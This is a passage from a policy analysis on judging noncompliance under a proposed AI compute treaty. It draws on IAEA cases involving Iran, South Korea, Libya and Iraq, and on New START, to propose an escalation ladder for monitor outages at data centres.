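In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson would require the agency to show first that a state failed to declare nuclear material or an activity, or removed material from safeguards. The failure must also be significant, and its purpose not clearly peaceful. The state then has to show that it meant no harm. A sensor outage does not meet the first condition, because nobody has found anything undeclared, but discovering 3,000 chips in an unlisted hall would.

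Refusing to cooperate is a breach in its own right. According to Carlson, if a state prevents the agency from doing its work, the Board needs no finding on diversion. He makes an exception for something like a major safety problem that keeps inspectors out for a limited time. In that case, the model agreement requires both sides to arrange a substitute promptly. No state had invoked that clause by 2022. The clause might have suited the Karaj workshop in the weeks after the sabotage if Iran had offered the inspectors another way to check.

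### From an anomaly to a vote

When the IAEA finds an anomaly, it first seeks clarification from the state and reports its concerns to the Board if they persist, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. The inspectors decide whether the facts look like noncompliance, and the governments on the Board decide whether to say so. In between, the Board can use paragraph 18 of the model agreement to declare that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" and demand it without delay.

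Iran went through each of these stages over uranium traces at undeclared sites. In June 2022 the Board called on Iran to work with the director general to resolve the open questions. In November, after he had reported no progress, the Board declared action "essential and urgent" (IAEA, 2023). It found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, almost 31 months later. A state could complete a hidden training run in a small fraction of that time.

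Most equipment trouble never reaches the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), by the agency's former head of safeguards, lists inconclusive camera and seal results, delayed access and unexplained material balances among the problems that may together justify a special report on a state. Goldschmidt leaves it to the agency's staff to judge when they do. In the case of Egypt, which the agency reported to the Board in 2005, he thought that the failures to declare material would probably not have justified a special report individually, but that their number and the years they covered did.

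Problems are common in nuclear safeguards. *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Goldschmidt, 2013) reviews the agency's leaked annual report for 2012. The agency did not get timely answers to its questions from 71 states. Thailand sent 81% of its accounting reports more than 40 days late, and Brazil 18%. Several states delayed inspectors or limited what they could do. None of these problems by itself led to a special report to the Board.

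Goldschmidt considers limits on inspectors a much stronger sign of noncompliance than late paperwork. He points out that inspectors had faced such limits before every recent finding of noncompliance, in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. That is good evidence, but its strength also depends on how many compliant states occasionally turn inspectors away, and outsiders can't work that out because the 2012 report didn't name the states involved. An inspectorate for data centres should therefore record every refused or delayed visit from the start, including at sites it trusts.

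Goldschmidt also quotes the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which gives interference with safeguards equipment as an example of noncompliance. By that standard, a failure that a state was proven to have staged would be a breach even if the state did nothing else forbidden while the monitor was not working.

### Two countries, two outcomes

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that it had discovered undeclared experiments at one of its own research institutes, where scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. In November the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed that this was a matter of "serious concern", but it passed no resolution and did not find the country in noncompliance. The following September the Board found Iran in noncompliance for "many failures and breaches", in the words of its resolution. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists 22 votes for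 the resolution, one against and 12 abstentions.

There were good reasons to treat the two differently. The table lists four states from a comparison in Carlson's earlier article, along with what the Board did in each case.

| Factor | Libya | Iran | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion, or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Under investigation | No | No |
| Programme with possible weapons-related elements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
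| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in very small amounts |
| Intention to scale up production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Obstruction of safeguards | No | Yes | No | No |
| Board's decision | Noncompliance, 2004 | Noncompliance, 2005 | Concern only, 2004 | No finding, 2005 |

All four states had done undeclared work with fissile material, so this can't explain the decisions. The states differed in the apparent purpose of the work and in whether it was going to grow.

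Goldschmidt agrees that South Korea's case was much less serious than Iran's but thinks the Board's decision was still wrong. The activities had gone on for years, and he notes that South Korea at first took some steps that looked like concealment, which fits poorly with the "no" in the table. He thinks politics played a dominant part in the decision. The Board had not yet ruled on Iran's worse violations, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

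Politics also delayed the decision on Iran. The director general reported its breaches in November 2003, but the Board took 22 months to call them noncompliance. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. Carlson adds that governments worried Iran might stop cooperating, or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if the Board ruled against it. The Board's 2005 resolution still did not specify when the case would go to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The Board referred it in February 2006.

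Iran then argued that the referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replied that the report on Libya hadn't used it either, and that a "breach of its obligation to comply" means the same thing. A compute treaty could avoid this argument by requiring the inspectorate to state in every report whether it is alleging noncompliance.

The Board's June 2025 finding rested more on what Iran had withheld than on what inspectors had caught it doing. The Board cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material at several sites, and added that the agency could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. Nineteen governments voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Governments that remember this may hesitate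 to vote for a finding against a state they would rather keep negotiating with, even though the timing doesn't show that the vote caused the attack.

### An agreed pause that turned into a refusal

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had no board to decide whether a gap counted as noncompliance. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and each judged for itself whether the other complied. In March 2020 they agreed to suspend inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Neither side carried out an inspection for more than two years, and neither called the gap a violation.

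In August 2022, when the United States was ready to resume inspections, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions stopped its own inspectors from reaching American bases, so resuming would favour Washington. In November it also postponed a meeting of the commission that the two countries used to settle disputes. On 31 January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, because it had refused to allow inspections or to meet. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

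The United States reported that without inspections it couldn't determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. It did not claim that Russia had exceeded the limit. No inspectors were on any base in either July or September 2022, but the gap became a violation when Russia withdrew its consent to inspections and then declined to discuss the matter.

A compute treaty will also need pauses in inspections, for epidemics, storms or a flooded data centre. Each pause should have an end date, after which the duty to admit inspectors resumes unless both sides renew the pause. New START's pause had no end date, which left room to argue about whether conditions had returned to normal.

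In two-party treaties, each side usually judges the other's compliance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases, and the paper argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. A treaty between the United States and China alone would probably resemble New START, with each side's findings accepted mainly at home.

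### Iraq: when missing records became hidden weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up for destruction under supervision, so the burden of proof lay with Iraq from the start. The Council increased that burden in Resolution 1441 of November 2002. It declared Iraq already in material breach, demanded a complete declaration within 30 days, and warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach.

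Iraq's answer ran to about 12,000 pages and left old questions open. Inspectors had documents suggesting that around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its remaining stocks in 1991, but it had few records of this. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, warned the Security Council against jumping to the conclusion that the missing agent existed, but said nobody could exclude it. In early March he estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. American forces invaded on 20 March (Arms Control Today, 2018).

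The occupying powers then searched the country without obstruction from its government. Charles Duelfer, who had been deputy head of the earlier UN commission, led the final part of the search and reported in 2004. He concluded that Iraq had indeed destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and he found no sign that it had resumed production. Soldiers found some old, abandoned shells but no usable stockpile.

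Iraq had still broken its obligations by hiding weapons from the inspectors and then destroying them without supervision. A finding of noncompliance was justified on the evidence of the time. The mistake was to read "Iraq cannot account for 1,000 tonnes" as "Iraq has 1,000 tonnes". The first statement was a reason for more inspections. Iraq couldn't easily have disproved the second, even by telling the truth, because it had destroyed the evidence along with the weapons.

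The same mistake would be easy to make with computing. If every monitor at the illustrative site were down for 72 hours and no records survived, the inspectorate could not account for about 10²⁵ operations, the most the site could have performed in that time. The figure would be the same for an honest site whose recorder burned out. The report to ministers should therefore give it as an upper limit, alongside any evidence of what the chips were doing, such as the building's electricity use.

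Iraq also shows that a state can lose the means to clear itself by destroying its own evidence, even for reasons unrelated to the treaty's purpose. An operator might delete three days of logs because they contain a customer's secrets, and later have no other way to show that it complied. A treaty should require operators to keep records for a fixed time after any outage and make early deletion a breach, so that nobody has to guess at the motive.

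### How AI proposals would judge an anomaly

Cankaya's draft distinguishes three results of a check in the evaluation room. If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, or produces data that don't match it, the operator fails outright. If a re-run doesn't reproduce the recorded output, somebody has to investigate, because the operator may have described the job wrongly, the equipment may be at fault, or the work may not be what the operator claimed. A disagreement between the computers that examine the evidence also starts an investigation.

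The draft comes closest to an automatic breach where it treats missing data as an outright failure. This is harsh on an honest operator, whose disks might cause up to two such failures a year by the earlier estimate. The inspectorate could clear the simplest failures, those caused by a single damaged bit, by calculation. A 1,500-byte packet contains 12,000 bits, and a computer can flip each one in turn and hash all the resulting versions in less than a second. If one version matches the stored hash, only that bit was damaged. Larger damage would need a second copy on another disk, which the treaty could require.

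For everything else, the draft relies on the escalating disclosure described earlier, which must end in a verdict of technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the investigation itself for later, calling it a partly political question. But an investigation may not always be able to reach either verdict. The IAEA needed about two years to trace its cameras' failures to neutrons, and it never learned what happened to the missing recording from Karaj. If investigators must choose between error and malice by a deadline, they will sometimes choose wrongly, and the accused state will know that they can.

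Paragraph 19 suggests a way around this problem. The Board can make its report without deciding what the state intended, because the question is whether the agency can still verify. A compute treaty could similarly allow a third verdict, "unresolved", with consequences short of a finding of noncompliance, such as a charge for the hours without sensor data, a memory wipe, or inspectors who stay on site. Malice would then matter only for the most severe response.

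Andersson Sundén and two colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a government has to be willing to accuse another. Several treaties let states demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site they suspect. The three write that states have historically not used this right when a great power backed the suspect. They propose that an AI treaty organisation send inspectors automatically whenever its monitoring network detects a large enough anomaly in computing, so that no government has to make the accusation.

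Whether this works depends on which stage of review triggers an inspection. At the false-alarm rates assumed earlier for 50 sites, inspecting after every raw alarm would mean 50 inspections a day. Inspecting only after technical review would mean one a day, or 365 a year, which is about an eighth of the roughly 3,000 verification activities the IAEA carries out each year at more than 1,300 facilities. That is a lot for 50 buildings, but perhaps manageable if some of the visits take an hour and the inspectors live nearby. Waiting for a joint investigation would leave only three or four inspections a year, but by then the state would have had weeks to remove any evidence of a violation.

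An automatic trigger starts an inspection, but someone still has to decide what the results mean. The three concede that this is harder for AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A rule that counts chips or operations avoids that judgement, unlike a ban on a type of training.

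### Automatic rules or judgement

Goldschmidt wants any special report on a state to count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly says otherwise. The Board could still decline to confirm it, but silence would no longer be enough to clear a state. He also proposed a firm timetable in 2008 for Syria, which had refused inspectors access to several sites. Syria would have had 30 days to open them, after which the Board would have asked for a *special inspection*, which goes beyond the routine visits.

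He anticipates the objection that his rule would lead the agency's staff to bury serious breaches in the annual summary to avoid setting off the process. He thinks they wouldn't dare, since covering up what later proved to be a weapons programme would ruin the agency's credibility. That is plausible for a large institution with a reputation to protect, but less convincing for a small bilateral inspectorate whose own government wants the treaty to survive.

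Goldschmidt's best evidence that an automatic rule need not be harsh is Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme and was dismantling it. In 2004 the Board found Libya in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. The United States lifted sanctions, and in 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council. Governments have less reason to avoid a finding of noncompliance if the punishment is decided separately.

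Carlson argues against finding noncompliance automatically. Read literally, the Statute could make any departure from an agreement noncompliance, and the Security Council would then have to deal with breaches as minor as late forms. He wants the Board to weigh what was undeclared, whether the breaches form a pattern, and how the state behaved. He adds that the Board's discretion should have limits and its decisions should be predictable. When he wrote, informal consultations on guidelines had been going on for years without a result.

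The illustrative site supports him on small cases. Fifty such sites would have about 10,000 monitor breakdowns a year. If technicians missed the repair deadline in 1% of them, because a part was out of stock or a road was closed, there would be 100 overdue repairs a year, or about two a week. No treaty could survive two findings of noncompliance a week. For large cases Goldschmidt has the better argument, because the illustrative site could perform more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 22 months, the length of the Board's discretion over Iran.

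The early steps impose little burden and can be undone, so they suit automatic rules, while a finding of noncompliance requires judgement. But the deadline for that judgement should be automatic. A governing body that has to vote within a week can still vote no, and it would have to do so openly. In a two-party treaty, the body would be evenly split and would probably deadlock. A panel of engineers from third countries could at least settle the facts, and any government that disagreed would have to explain why.

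### A ladder for the illustrative site

The table combines the IAEA's steps, Goldschmidt's deadlines and the rules suggested in earlier sections. Its numbers are examples that no treaty or agency has adopted.

| Step | Evidence | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged fault | A monitor stops, or sends data that nobody can use | The operator reports it within an hour and helps to restore it within its grace period | Duty engineers from both sides |
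| Overdue repair | The grace period has run out and the monitor still isn't working | The affected chips or cable go off at once, and the operator explains the delay within seven days | Nobody, as the rule is automatic |
| Unexplained gap | After an audit, more than 10²⁴ operations remain unaccounted for, or a recount comes up short | The state has 30 days to supply records, access and witnesses | A technical panel that includes engineers from third countries |
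| Obstruction | The state refuses entry, keeps back the broken unit or the records, or blocks a replacement, and offers no equivalent check | 24 hours to give way or agree on a substitute | The head of the inspectorate, once the panel has confirmed the facts |
| Finding | Proof of a breach, or obstruction that leaves the inspectorate unable to exclude one | A vote within seven days | The treaty's governing body, or each government in a two-party treaty |

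A state need not pass through every step. Film of a crew removing undeclared chips would go straight to a vote, and a state that turned inspectors away on the first morning would face the 24-hour deadline that day. States can also move back down the steps. If the missing records turn up, the panel closes the case.

Suppose a fault in a shared recorder stops every current sensor at the site at midnight on Monday. The engineers log it and inspectors leave for the site. By midnight on Tuesday the sensors are still not working, so the operator switches off the chips. The site could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in those 24 hours. If the network taps kept running, the inspectorate audits 3,000 of their records, and if all of them are clean, at most about 10²² operations could be hidden among them. That is far below the limit, so the inspectorate closes the case as a late repair.

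If the taps failed too, there is no independent record to audit and the gap is unexplained. The panel then looks at other evidence, such as the building's electricity bill or a hash of the logs that reached the inspectorate during the night. If that evidence doesn't settle the matter, but the state has handed over the recorder, allowed a recount and accepted a memory wipe, the panel records the gap as unresolved and the missing hours count against the site's quota. There is no vote, because the state has done everything an honest state could do.

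If the state instead refuses the wipe, the case becomes obstruction. Carlson's safety exception should apply here, so a state that cites a chemical leak could keep inspectors out if it let them seal the doors and watch from outside. Concealment could count as obstruction too. The Uppsala database contains seven treaty clauses that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties, and a similar clause would cover a state that draped a tarpaulin over a loading bay the week its cameras failed.

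The ladder is quick by the standards of nuclear diplomacy, but the chips can do a lot of computing before the vote. If the state refuses at the earliest opportunity, the vote comes up to nine days after the failure, and a site that kept running throughout could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations by then. Only switching off the chips can stop such a run, and a state that has decided to break the treaty openly won't do that, even after a finding of noncompliance. The other side would know within a day or two, however, because it can tell from the power line outside the building that the chips are still on.

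A harder case is a state that stages one gap, runs a short forbidden job, destroys the traces and then cooperates fully. This ladder counts the missing hours against the state but never leads to a finding of noncompliance. To limit the damage, the treaty could add up each site's unexplained gaps and require the panel to send the case to a vote once the year's total passes 10²⁵ operations. Three site-wide gaps of 24 hours would be enough. Treating every unexplained gap as noncompliance would catch the state the first time, but if each honest site had one such gap every ten years, 50 honest sites would produce five wrongful findings a year.
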